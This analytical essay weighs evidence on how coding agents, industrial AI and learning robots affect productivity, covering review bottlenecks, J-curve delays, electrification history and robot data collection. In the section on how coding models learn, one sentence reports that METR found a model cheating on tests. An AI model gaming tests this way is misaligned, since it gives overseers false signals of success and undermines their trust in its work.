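Independent researchers have studied the same question in public code. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) examined GitHub projects that began receiving pull requests from coding agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. They compared each project's monthly activity before and after adoption with that of similar projects that adopted agents later or not at all. Because projects started in different months, a change that affected all of GitHub at once would also show up in the comparison projects.

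The researchers split the adopting projects by whether they already showed traces of an AI code editor such as Cursor. They matched the 401 projects without traces to 606 comparison projects, and the 117 with traces to 73.

| Average change after adopting agents | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from code-checking software | +18% | +19% |
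| Complexity of the code | +35% | +43% |

In projects new to AI, commits more than doubled in the first month and then settled at a lower level. In the other group, neither the 3 per cent rise nor the 6 per cent fall is distinguishable from zero, and by the sixth month the estimates had turned clearly negative. The 19 per cent rise in warnings in that group is also not statistically significant, but the rise in complexity is. Complex code is harder to understand, so it takes longer to change and review.

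Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects with earlier AI tools had already made the easy gains, and that the time spent sorting and reviewing agents' changes cancelled out the remaining gains. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure review time. The projects that already used AI editors were also busier (a median of 740 pull requests against 122) and more popular, and large projects may absorb changes slowly whether or not they have used AI before.

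The estimated gains may also be too high, because the study included only projects with at least ten pull requests from agents, which leaves out those that tried an agent briefly and gave up. In the group with earlier AI editors, complexity was already higher than in the comparison projects two months before the first agent arrived, so agents can't have caused all of the difference. The data end in November 2025, before the agents that most programmers now use.

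### Why review is often the limit

Reviewers have to understand a change they did not write and judge whether it belongs in the project. Agents can produce changes around the clock, but reviewers' working hours stay the same. A reviewer who has ten hours a week and spends 30 minutes on each change can review 20 a week. If review time has grown in line with the length of pull requests, which rose by about 64 per cent in DX's data, the same reviewer can now review 12.

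Harvey's talk *AI is an Amplifier* (2026) treats code review as a bottleneck that engineering leaders have to get past. Some of the burden seems to fall on those leaders. According to InfoQ, leaders in Atlassian's 2026 survey reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

A team can relieve the bottleneck by keeping changes small, reserving careful review for risky code, or having another AI model do a first pass. The last option takes the least human effort but is probably the hardest to trust, because two models trained on similar code may overlook the same mistake. If they do, the change ships sooner but the fault appears after release, and DORA would count it as instability.

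### Teams that do finish more

Some organisations have turned faster coding into more finished changes. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify more than doubled the number of changes it merges each month, and reworked its testing, monitoring and ability to reverse bad releases to cope. At Anthropic, merged changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Coelho records that the company then had to replace Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, because Git could not handle the volume. Riggins's first reaction was to ask what all the changes were for, a fair question because neither company's count shows how much customers gained.

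CircleCI also looked at the 20 organisations with the most main-branch activity and found that their runs had risen by 72 per cent in a year. This overstates what a typical good team could achieve, because any group chosen for being busiest now will tend to show unusual growth. About a third of these organisations' automated runs were also started by a schedule or some other trigger rather than by new code, so more runs need not mean more changes. Still, they had only 1.3 feature-branch runs for each main-branch run, compared with 3.9 at the median, which suggests that they redid less of their work.

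Ordinary teams improved as well. The success rate on main branches recovered from 70.8 per cent to 76.7 per cent by the second quarter of 2026, and by August developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. Yet the median team's rate of finished work did not change between the second quarter and August, so broken builds can't have been the only thing limiting output. Review or a shortage of people's attention is another likely cause. Some teams may also have had no more work worth finishing.

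### A robot and a press

The same arithmetic applies on a production line. Suppose a press stamps a metal part every 12 seconds, or 300 an hour, and a feeder holds the next sheet ready. A worker can load the feeder every 10 seconds. Replacing the worker with a robot that loads it every 6 seconds may save on wages, but it will not increase output, because the press still makes 300 parts an hour.

Faster loading does help if the press has no feeder and must stand open for 4 seconds of each 12-second cycle while someone loads it. Halving the loading time then shortens the cycle to 10 seconds and raises output by 20 per cent, in line with Amdahl's law for a step that takes a third of the cycle.

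Now suppose the factory runs one eight-hour shift a day, making 2,400 parts, and can't find people to work at night. A robot that loads only 200 sheets an hour, well below the worker's pace, could make another 1,600 parts overnight and raise daily output by two-thirds. This robot would come last in a test of loading speed, but it would increase output by running the press when it would otherwise be idle.

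If the assembly line can use only 3,000 parts a day, 600 of the night shift's extra parts are useful and the other 1,000 become stock. Reliability also matters more when nobody is there to help. If the robot succeeds with 99.9 per cent of sheets and stops at its first failure until morning, it will make about 800 parts on an average night, half of what it could make without a failure. A slower robot that can clear its own jams might easily make more.

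### Where physical work has its code review

Inspection is the factory equivalent of code review, but it usually works differently. Every pull request is new, so each one needs some judgement. A factory that makes the same bracket 100,000 times can check the first few closely, approve the process and then measure samples. Toyota built machines that stop when they detect a fault, so workers don't have to watch every operation. In a warehouse, a barcode scan and a weighing scale can catch many wrong items in a second or two. These checks are more like automated tests than human review, and where they are good enough, faster robots will quite likely increase output.

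Other physical work needs approval from people who cannot easily work faster. In many places an inspector has to see a building's wiring before anyone closes the wall, so if a robot wires a house in half the time, the builders may just wait longer for the inspector. In the European Union a qualified person has to certify each batch of a medicine before the maker can sell it. Such checks tend to come before the next step because physical mistakes can be expensive or impossible to undo, while a programmer can reverse a bad merge.

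For general-purpose robots, the closest equivalent to code review is probably the check after they change jobs. Suppose engineers need eight hours to reprogram a conventional machine for a new product, then four hours to check the first parts and confirm that the new set-up is safe. A robot that learns the job from ten minutes of instruction still needs the four-hour check, so the changeover falls from 12 hours to a little over four. The check hardly matters if the factory changes products once a month. But if the factory uses the robot's flexibility to switch products every day, it spends four hours a day waiting for approval, and the people who approve the set-up become the bottleneck.

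## Reorganisation costs and delayed gains

A firm can often relieve a bottleneck by rewriting procedures, retraining staff or moving machines. Economists call spending on such changes complementary investment, because a new tool yields its full benefit only when combined with them. The costs come before the benefits, so a firm may do worse for a while after adopting a useful tool. Electricity is the best-known example.

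### Electric motors in factories

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David published *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which tried to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. David pointed out that factories had taken about forty years to benefit much from electricity, and argued that the gains from computers might be similarly delayed.

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole floor.

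*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machines to about 1883. Owners began by replacing the steam engine with a motor and keeping the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor. Later, "group drive" gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and "unit drive" gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts.

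Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes single-storey factories where materials moved quickly from one machine to the next. These buildings were lighter because they no longer had to support shafting. Owners could also alter one department without shutting down the others.

Electricity supplied just over half of the power in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output had grown less than 1 per cent a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it, but in the 1920s it grew more than 5 per cent a year faster. According to Devine's paper, factories produced 64 per cent more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5 per cent fewer hours of work and only 8 per cent more capital.

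Much of the delay was rational, because a steam-powered factory in good condition was still worth running, and rebuilding it would have meant scrapping equipment with years of life left. Electricity from utilities also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914. Many owners switched to unit drive when they put up new buildings during the investment boom of the 1920s.

Electricity doesn't explain all of that decade's gains. Relative to prices, hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years before, mainly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Employers therefore had good reason to use labour better, whatever powered their machines. But David and Wright also found that the industries that electrified most tended to raise their output per unit of capital most, which higher wages alone would not explain.

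### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turned this kind of delay into a formal model. It starts from growth accounting, a method that the economist Robert Solow developed in the 1950s:

g_Y = s_K × g_K + s_L × g_L + g_A

Here g_Y is the growth of output, g_K the growth of capital and g_L the growth of labour. The weights s_K and s_L are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. The last term, g_A, is total factor productivity growth, which is the output growth that the other terms do not explain. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent a year, capital by 3 per cent with a share of one third, and labour by 1.5 per cent with a share of two thirds. Capital and labour then contribute one percentage point each, and productivity growth contributes the remaining percentage point.

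The method works only if statisticians record all the output and all the capital. They count machines and buildings as investment, but they miss most of the value of training and redesigned procedures. When employees spend a month learning a new system, their hours count as labour but the skills they gain don't count as output, so measured productivity falls. Later, those skills help raise output with no recorded increase in capital, so the figures exaggerate productivity growth. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

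For a single kind of investment, the size of the error is

true productivity growth − measured productivity growth = (m − 1) × i × (g_I − g_K)

where m is the value of all the investment, recorded and unrecorded, for each dollar recorded. The recorded investment is a share i of output, g_I is the growth rate of that investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the stock of capital it has built up.

Suppose firms spend 1 per cent of output on AI equipment, and each dollar comes with two dollars of unrecorded training and redesign. If this spending grows by 30 per cent a year and the stock of equipment by 10 per cent, official figures understate productivity growth by 2 × 0.01 × (0.30 − 0.10), or 0.4 percentage points a year. Some years later, spending might be 3 per cent of output and growing by only 2 per cent a year, while the stock still grows by 10 per cent. The figures would then overstate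 productivity growth by about 0.5 points a year. Once spending and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms continue to make unrecorded investments.

The same thing can happen in one firm. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce goods worth $10 million a year. The firm assigns ten of them to redesign and training for two years. The ten then return to production, and the firm produces 6 per cent more than before.

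| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Goods produced per year | $10m | $9m | $10.6m |
| Measured output per employee | $100,000 | $90,000 | $106,000 |
| Unrecorded redesign and training per year | none | $1m | none |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent for two years and then rises by 18 per cent, so a manager who judged the project at the end of the second year would see only the loss. If we value the redesign at what it cost, total output stayed at $10 million in each of those years, made up of $9 million of goods and $1 million of redesign. The later gain of $0.6 million a year is the return on an unrecorded $2 million asset. Ignoring interest, the firm gets its money back three years and four months after the project ends.

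The size of these hidden investments is harder to establish. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that AI could explain all of a recent slowdown in American growth if firms in 2017 had made $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment for every recorded dollar spent on AI. They thought this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when AI spending was much smaller. In the journal version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that productivity was 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017, once hidden investments tied to computer hardware and software were counted.

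Those estimates rely on share prices. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, the method attributes part of the excess to assets missing from the accounts. But share prices can also be high because a firm has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and the method would then count assets that don't exist. The mechanism is therefore better supported than the estimates of its size.

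### AI in American factories

In the model, the dip is only a measurement error, because the firm is producing something valuable that the statistics miss. The dip could also be a real loss if the new system disrupts work that used to go well. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Brynjolfsson co-wrote, found evidence of such losses in manufacturing.

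The researchers worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data on about 28,500 plants in 2021, and also compared about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017. The AI they studied predated ChatGPT and included machine vision, software that predicts when equipment will fail, guided vehicles and AI-enabled robots. About 23 per cent of plants used AI in 2021.

*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that among otherwise similar plants, those with one standard deviation more AI use were 1.3 per cent less productive. Comparing each firm with itself between 2012 and 2017 showed a loss of about 2 per cent. The difference is probably not just a result of struggling plants adopting more AI, because a plant's earlier productivity did not predict its AI use.

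A third method produced a far larger loss, 44 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 13 to 65 per cent. It relies on a survey question about what had prevented or delayed AI use. Plants that did not name a lack of AI expertise used slightly more AI, and McElheran and colleagues treated this difference as a natural experiment. The estimate applies only to plants that adopted AI only because they had the expertise, which made up about 3 per cent of the sample and were less digitised than average.

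The 44 per cent figure is fragile even for the plants it describes. Plants that did not report the barrier used only 0.08 standard deviations more AI and produced about 6 per cent less per worker. The method attributes that whole productivity gap to the small difference in AI use, which in effect multiplies the gap by twelve. If managers who named the barrier were simply better informed, the estimate would be far too large. It is some reassurance that McElheran and colleagues found no clear productivity gap in two groups of plants where the survey answer did not predict AI use. Still, 1 to 2 per cent is a much safer estimate of the typical loss.

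Firms that used AI in 2017 and survived to 2021 grew faster than others over those four years. AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 0.8 per cent more growth in employment and 0.3 per cent more in labour productivity. The productivity gain is small compared with the earlier loss of about 2 per cent, although the two productivity measures differ somewhat. The average user had probably not recovered that loss by 2021. McElheran and colleagues say that their data can't show when the returns become positive, and that the later growth is probably overstated because the worst-performing firms may have dropped out.

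The estimates for 2012 to 2017 imply that firms about 13 years old broke even on AI, while younger firms gained and older ones lost. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets also lost less.

Older plants may have lost more because AI displaced practices that worked. In plants at least 25 years old, heavier AI use led to fewer structured management practices, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures and making sure they know the production targets. McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half of the productivity loss at older plants to this decline. Their estimate uses the same survey question as the 44 per cent figure, so its size is uncertain, but the explanation is plausible because experienced workers know a great deal that sensors don't record.

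Plants that used more AI had more unfinished goods waiting between production stages, bought more industrial robots and employed fewer people in the short run. This is the closest available evidence on general-purpose robots, because it concerns physical production and includes some robots. But most of the AI it covers is used for inspection, prediction or scheduling, and a plant can get a forecast wrong without having to rearrange its factory floor.

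### The dip in software teams

Coding tools are easy to start using, so any dip in productivity should be shorter than a factory's. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) still tells managers to expect one. Staff need time to learn the tools and to check more code, and testing and approval have to catch up with the extra volume. The notes to a podcast episode, DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), put the dip at one to three months. That is at best a rough guide, because DORA calls the dip's depth and length "unpredictable" and bases its forecast partly on earlier changes, such as the automation of software releases.

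InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) sets out DORA's illustrative calculation of the return on AI spending. An organisation with 500 people who cost $176,000 each spends $8.4 million on AI and gains $11.6 million in the first year, a return of 39 per cent, and recovers its spending in about eight months. The gain equals 13 per cent of the payroll, and if the gain were 28 per cent smaller, the return would be zero. DORA calls this a "high-uncertainty estimate", and it is not evidence that firms get such returns.

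InfoQ also reports that Stanford researchers found AI raises productivity by 35 to 40 per cent on simple tasks in new projects, but often by 10 per cent or less on complex old code. In manufacturing, young firms also did better with AI. Like new projects, they had less existing work for the new tool to fit around.

Some complementary investments in software are very cheap. One is an instruction file for coding agents, with rules such as running certain checks before finishing. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, returned to the open-source projects in which Agarwal, He and Vasilescu had measured the effects of agents, and separated those with such files from those without. Among projects for which agents were the first AI tool, the changes after adoption were:

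| | No instruction files | Instruction files |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the code | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings from code-checking software | +24% | +14% |
| Commits per month | +38% | +28% |

The evidence is too weak to conclude that instruction files halve the damage. Projects with these files were also more popular and more active, so their maintainers may have been more careful. Fewer than 4 per cent of these projects had committed the files before the month the agent arrived, so most teams were not preparing for it. If the two complexity estimates are treated as independent, the gap between them is only about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test.

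Many teams skip even this investment. Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026), in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, looked for instruction files, specifications and similar aids in projects that had received pull requests from AI agents. They estimated that 21.7 per cent had at least one, although the share was 65.3 per cent among the most popular projects.

Language models accept instructions in ordinary language, work with the code and documents a firm already has, and run on its existing computers, which probably explains much of their rapid adoption. But electric motors were also easy to adopt while factories kept their shafts and belts, and the large gains came later, from changing the layout. Ease of adoption is therefore a poor guide to how much a firm could gain by reorganising around a tool, and weak evidence that language models need less reorganisation than earlier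 technologies. Spotify and Anthropic both had to rework their systems to cope with the extra code.

### Telling delay from failure

People can use a J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing result. DORA warns that leaders may mistake the dip for failure and withdraw funding. That is a real danger, but a failing project shows the same dip. In the example of the firm with 100 employees, the accounts for the first two years would look the same if the redesign were worthless.

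A firm going through a J-curve should be able to show what it is investing in, such as hours of training or rewritten procedures. If it has bought a tool and changed nothing else, it has no hidden asset that could produce a later gain. Managers should also commit in advance to a date and a size for the recovery, such as payback within eight months, so that the forecast can be proved wrong.

Experience should make the initial dip in output smaller. If a company installs the same system in five plants, the fifth should lose less output than the first, and plants that spend more on training should recover sooner. If every installation goes equally badly, the company isn't learning, and there is little reason to expect gains later.

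Researchers also have to count the firms that close, because leaving them out can make average productivity seem to recover when no firm has improved. Suppose ten firms each start with a productivity of 100, and after adopting a tool, five fall to 95 and five to 85. The average is 90. If three of the weaker firms then close, the average of the remaining seven is about 92.

Studies of AI adoption also need to separate the effects of reorganisation from those of improvements in the tool. DORA's surveys linked AI to lower throughput in 2024 and higher throughput in 2025, as a J-curve would predict, but the models improved a great deal in between, which could also explain the rise. A fairer test would give several teams the same model at the same time and compare those that had already reworked their testing with those that had not.

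The short dip that DevOps Paradox describes cannot explain all the weak results in software. CircleCI found that the median team was finishing work at the same rate in August 2026 as in the second quarter, though by then most developers had been using AI for well over three months. A defender of the J-curve could argue, perhaps with some truth, that each new generation of tools starts another dip. But if new tools arrive every few months, the theory would then fit even a dip that never ends.

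### What robots need around them

A conventional factory robot requires a lot of complementary investment. Engineers build frames, called fixtures, that hold each part in a known position. They rearrange the floor so that parts arrive within the robot's reach, usually put up a fence, and connect the robot to the software that schedules production. Someone also has to maintain the robot.

Robots that can see and adapt should need fewer fixtures. Suppose a plant makes 50 products, and each needs a fixture that takes 20 hours to design and build, or 1,000 hours in total. If a robot with cameras can pick up all but ten of the products from an ordinary bin, the total falls to 200 hours. A plant with a single product would save 20 hours at most. Some fixtures will remain however capable the robot is, because the manufacturing process itself requires them. For example, two pieces of metal have to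 be held exactly in place while a machine welds them, whether a person or a robot put them there.

The savings are therefore largest where production is most varied, but AI may also be hardest to get working there. McElheran and colleagues point out that workshops making small batches to order often have too few repeated examples to train a machine-vision system. Robot foundation models trained on data from other sites might overcome this, if that training transfers well enough.

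A robot that fits through ordinary doors and reaches ordinary shelves could also reduce the cost of changing a building's layout. This matters most in homes, which owners will not rebuild for a robot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) cite Alexander Kleiner, who left academic research to join the robot vacuum maker iRobot. He found it much harder to build robots for millions of different homes than for the handful of settings in most research papers. The developer has to pay for a robot that can cope with the building when the customer doesn't adapt it.

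Maintenance costs are less likely to shrink. A walking robot with two hands has many more joints than a simple arm, as well as batteries that need charging and eventually replacing. A site with three robots may not have enough work for a full-time technician, yet it can't wait days for one to visit. Sites with hundreds of robots can spread the cost of a technician more easily.

The links between robots and a company's software could be simple at first. To match a box to its order, a warehouse robot could in principle read the same screen or barcode label that a worker uses. This would avoid changing the company's systems, but a direct connection would be faster and would also signal to the software when the robot had stopped.

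The losses at older plants suggest another, less obvious cost. The person who loads a press may notice that the metal sheets are arriving slightly bent and tell the supplier. A robot that loads sheets well may keep loading bent ones. A factory that replaces the worker with a robot needs another way to catch such problems, and managers may not realise they relied on the worker for this until the defects reach customers.

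Putting a human-shaped robot into a workplace designed for people is like connecting an electric motor to the old line shaft. It avoids most of the disruption, so it may be the fastest way to start, but the larger gains may require buildings designed for robots. Amazon began to do something like this after it bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012. Kiva's low, wheeled robots carry whole shelves to workers, so the storage area no longer needs aisles for people to walk along. An owner with a serviceable warehouse has little reason to rebuild it for robots, so much of the benefit might not come until firms put up new buildings, as happened with electricity in the 1920s.

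## Learning from use

Firms can benefit from a tool that improves after they buy it, and Levine expects robots to improve partly through use. He told Patel that he thinks less about when general-purpose robots will be complete than about when the "flywheel" will start. In this learning loop, robots at work would produce experience that developers use to make them better, and better robots would then get more work.

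### What a learning loop needs

For a learning loop to work, use must produce data, the data must show whether the work succeeded, training on that data must make the tool more capable, and greater capability must lead to more use.

Any of these can fail. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg points out in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that factories have thousands of robots working around the clock but save little of their data. If a robot packs a box badly and the box bursts in a lorry two days later, the recording may still count as a success. More training data adds little when the millionth weld looks just like the first. And a customer with enough work for three robots won't buy a fourth just because the software has improved.

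A loop can also slow down while all four links hold. Suppose each tenfold increase in data halves a robot's failure rate. Each halving must then bring ten times as much use, or the next tenfold increase will take longer. If it brings only four times as much, each tenfold increase takes 2.5 times as long as the one before. Failures, which are often the most useful recordings, also become rarer. A drop in the failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent cuts the number of failures in 1,000 attempts from 20 to one.

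### How coding models learn

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Coding suits this method because tests can judge an attempt in seconds without human supervision. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, partly by running its answers to programming problems against test cases. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* describes a general shift of this kind, in which developers first trained language models to imitate text from the web and later added practice in artificial environments designed for the purpose.

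Such practice doesn't need users. A developer can collect old bugs from public projects, have the model try to fix them and run each project's tests. Coding models could therefore have improved a great deal even if few people had used them, which weakens them as evidence for Levine's loop. Tests can also reward cheating, which METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

AI developers have learned from users too. In early 2022 OpenAI released models trained to follow instructions. It had paid contractors to write and rank answers to requests, many of them from customers using earlier versions. The contractors preferred the answers of a new model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In September 2025 the maker of Cursor described a more automatic method, in which it trained its code-completion model on whether programmers accepted each suggestion. It reported that the new version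 made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

That same month, Patel asked Levine why language models had no obvious loop of this kind. Millions of people used them, yet Claude was not learning to do every job in the economy. Levine replied that a loop already existed but relied on people, because every company that deploys a language model looks at what the model does and adjusts it. He thought an automatic version was very close.

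The OpenAI and Cursor examples support Levine, but they only partly answer Patel. Accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke and reveals something about a few lines of code, but not whether the program was worth writing. In other office work this feedback is often missing, because a lawyer who gets a poor draft from a model may rewrite it without reporting what was wrong. Where people have to supply the feedback, the loop can run only as fast as they can review the work.

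### How large the shortage of robot data is

Robot developers started with far fewer examples to imitate than language model developers did. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, a thousand times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of recordings. He concluded that, at current rates of collection, it would take 100,000 years to give a robot a training set the size of ChatGPT's.

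That figure depends heavily on the rate of collection staying the same. If developers recorded a year's worth of data this year and doubled the amount every year, they would have 100,000 years' worth after 17 years. If they multiplied it by ten every year, it would take six years. Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours, a little over a year's worth, for its first model. By November 2025 it was training on tens of thousands of hours.

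*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a reply to one of Goldberg's talks, reaches a much lower figure. It sets a target of 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Meta's Llama 2, and assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens a second. With a generous allowance for wasted time, collecting them would take one robot 70,000 years, or a thousand robots 70 years. The post then adds ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every year of robot data, divides the 70 years by ten twice, and arrives at 0.7 years for the thousand robots.

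The last step contains a mistake. One year of robot data, ten of simulation and ten of video add up to 21 years, not 100, so the answer should be about 3.3 years. This is still far below 100,000, but it assumes that a year of simulation or video teaches as much as a year of varied work by a real robot. The post warns that this may be false. It also points out that most working robots repeat one job in one place, so they produce little useful training data.

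Robots may also need less data of their own than Goldberg's comparison implies, because they can start from general models that already contain a lot of information about the world. In September 2026 an OpenAI employee connected the company's general language model, GPT-6 Astra, to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) calls the result after five attempts "astonishingly good". Painting is a forgiving test, though, because the arm can move slowly and a misplaced stroke breaks nothing.

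### Teleoperation, video and simulation

Teleoperation produces data that match a robot's abilities, because the robot makes every movement. But each hour of recording occupies both a robot and a person. Potter adds that only a fraction of the recordings are useful, and that the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work hard to demonstrate.

Video of people is far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it, but he doubts it can teach robots to handle objects, because software can't recover precise finger movements from flat images. Later results suggest he was too pessimistic. In Figure's trial in 30 homes, earlier training on human behaviour raised the success rate from 9 to 56 per cent. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents a robot model that the company first trained on images, sound and especially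 video. It ranked first on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, with fewer than half the parameters of the previous best open model. A model can apparently learn from video how objects and scenes change, and then the exact motor commands from a smaller set of robot recordings.

Simulation works well for walking and flying but much less well for handling objects. Grip depends on friction and on tiny changes in the shape of a surface, and Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Vedder nevertheless expects robots to follow the path of language models, learning first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in simulators that developers build from real scenes. If he is right, robots could do most of their practice without customers, as coding models do. Robots might then improve faster than Levine expects, but less of the improvement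 would come from the learning loop.

People can also teach a robot by talking to it. Levine told Patel that his team first teleoperated its robots while working on π0.5, a model that Physical Intelligence released in April 2025. Once the model was good enough, they found that they could improve it by standing next to the robot and saying things like "pick up the cup" and "put the cup in the sink". These instructions taught the model which step to take next, and it could already carry out each one. Speaking takes much less skill than guiding a pair of mechanical arms, so ordinary customers might be able to teach robots this way. Spoken instructions won't help a robot that chooses the right step but keeps dropping the cup.

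### Practising on real robots

A robot that only imitates people will rarely become faster or more reliable than the people it imitates. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to get past this limit. The method starts with a model that has already learned a task from demonstrations, and then has three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task repeatedly. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes control to correct a mistake.
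2. A second model learns to estimate, from the camera images, how much longer the robot will need to succeed. A fumble makes this estimate jump, so the system can tell which movements helped even though a person marked only the final result.
3. The robot's model trains on all the attempts, with each movement labelled as better or worse than a threshold. When the robot works, the software asks it only for the better kind.

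Training on bad movements as well as good ones lets the developers use nearly everything they record. Expert corrections count as good by default, but Amin and colleagues found that these corrections were not enough. An expert who takes over disrupts the robot's work, and even experts are inconsistent and can do little to change its overall speed.

On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the method more than doubled successful completions per hour and cut the failure rate by more than half. If a robot goes from ten failures in 100 attempts to five, it needs half as many interventions per attempt. If it also works twice as fast, it needs about as many interventions per hour as before but finishes roughly twice as much work.

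These are gains from deliberate practice on one task at a time, and Amin and colleagues say that even a single round often improved the results significantly. But a loop has to keep producing gains, and one good round is little evidence that it will. *Learning while Deploying* (2026), from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot and university researchers, gives better evidence that one model can improve on several jobs together. Sixteen two-armed robots shared a model across eight tasks, including restocking groceries, and people still stepped in to correct them. The model's average success rate reached 95 per cent as the robots gained experience, with the largest gains on the longest tasks.

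*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment with up to 96 robots in which people gave no demonstrations or corrections after the initial training. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure and searched for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet. The shared model then trained more heavily on what the successful robots had done at those moments, so a robot could benefit from another robot's solution to its problem.

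Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, as failures fell from 25 in 120 trials to two in 120. Both sets of trials used two robots that had not collected any of the training data. Some part of the system broke down every 22 minutes on average, but faults took up only 1.3 per cent of the robots' time. Larger fleets generally did better, but every robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more hours of data. The result therefore can't show whether 96 robots learn more in one hour than one robot learns in 96 hours.

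People still marked every attempt as a success or failure and reset the objects afterwards, which is a lot of labour with 96 robots. A packing line could do some of this as part of normal work, because the next phone arrives anyway and a scale or camera can check the finished box. In a home, somebody would have to notice the robot's mistakes, such as putting towels in the wrong cupboard.

### Opening the models to other companies

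In October 2026 Physical Intelligence, which reportedly still had no revenue, began letting other companies adapt its models through an online interface. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the process. A company uploads recordings of its own robot, fine-tunes a model on Physical Intelligence's computers, and runs the robot over the internet. It then uses the robot's failures to decide what to record next. If the robot fails when a garment arrives inside out, for example, the company records more demonstrations with inside-out garments.

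The early users have very different machines. Actor runs a wheel loader with nobody in the cab at a commercial site in Utah, where it scoops material into a dump truck. Almond spent four days on the routine and got its two-armed robot to smooth the rough edges of parts for more robots of the same kind. Physical Intelligence chose these examples and gives no success rates for them. They are decent evidence that outsiders can get a robot working without the company's engineers, but much weaker evidence that the robot will work reliably.

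OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside developers in a similar way in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Developers found uses that OpenAI had not planned, and OpenAI later used their prompts to help train models to follow instructions. Physical Intelligence hopes for something similar and says that it learns how to improve its models from their wider use.

Anyone with access to GPT-3 could try a new idea in a minute by typing it. A robotics company needs a robot, a workplace and a set of demonstrations before it can learn whether its idea works, so each test takes days. Robots also need a more reliable network connection than chatbots do, and some of Physical Intelligence's early users had trouble with theirs. A three-second pause in a chatbot is slightly annoying. But Tobi Springenberg, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, says in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for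 Any Task* that the company's models plan only a second or two of movement at a time, so a robot that loses its connection for longer must stop, perhaps while holding a full cup. A company could avoid this by running the model on a computer inside the robot, if the model is small enough.

### Robots that learn from paid work

Deployment could in theory be the cheapest source of data. Springenberg's colleague Karol Hausman argues in the same interview that the cost of collecting it is "basically negative", because customers pay for the work that produces it. This is true only once a robot is reliable enough to earn more than it costs to run and supervise.

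To address the shortage, Goldberg proposes starting with robots that already meet this condition. He would combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as hand-designed methods for planning a safe path, so that the robots work well enough to sell. They would then collect data while working and gradually take on related tasks. The Robot Report contrasts this with the view of Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang that training on huge datasets will make humanoid robots widely capable within a few years.

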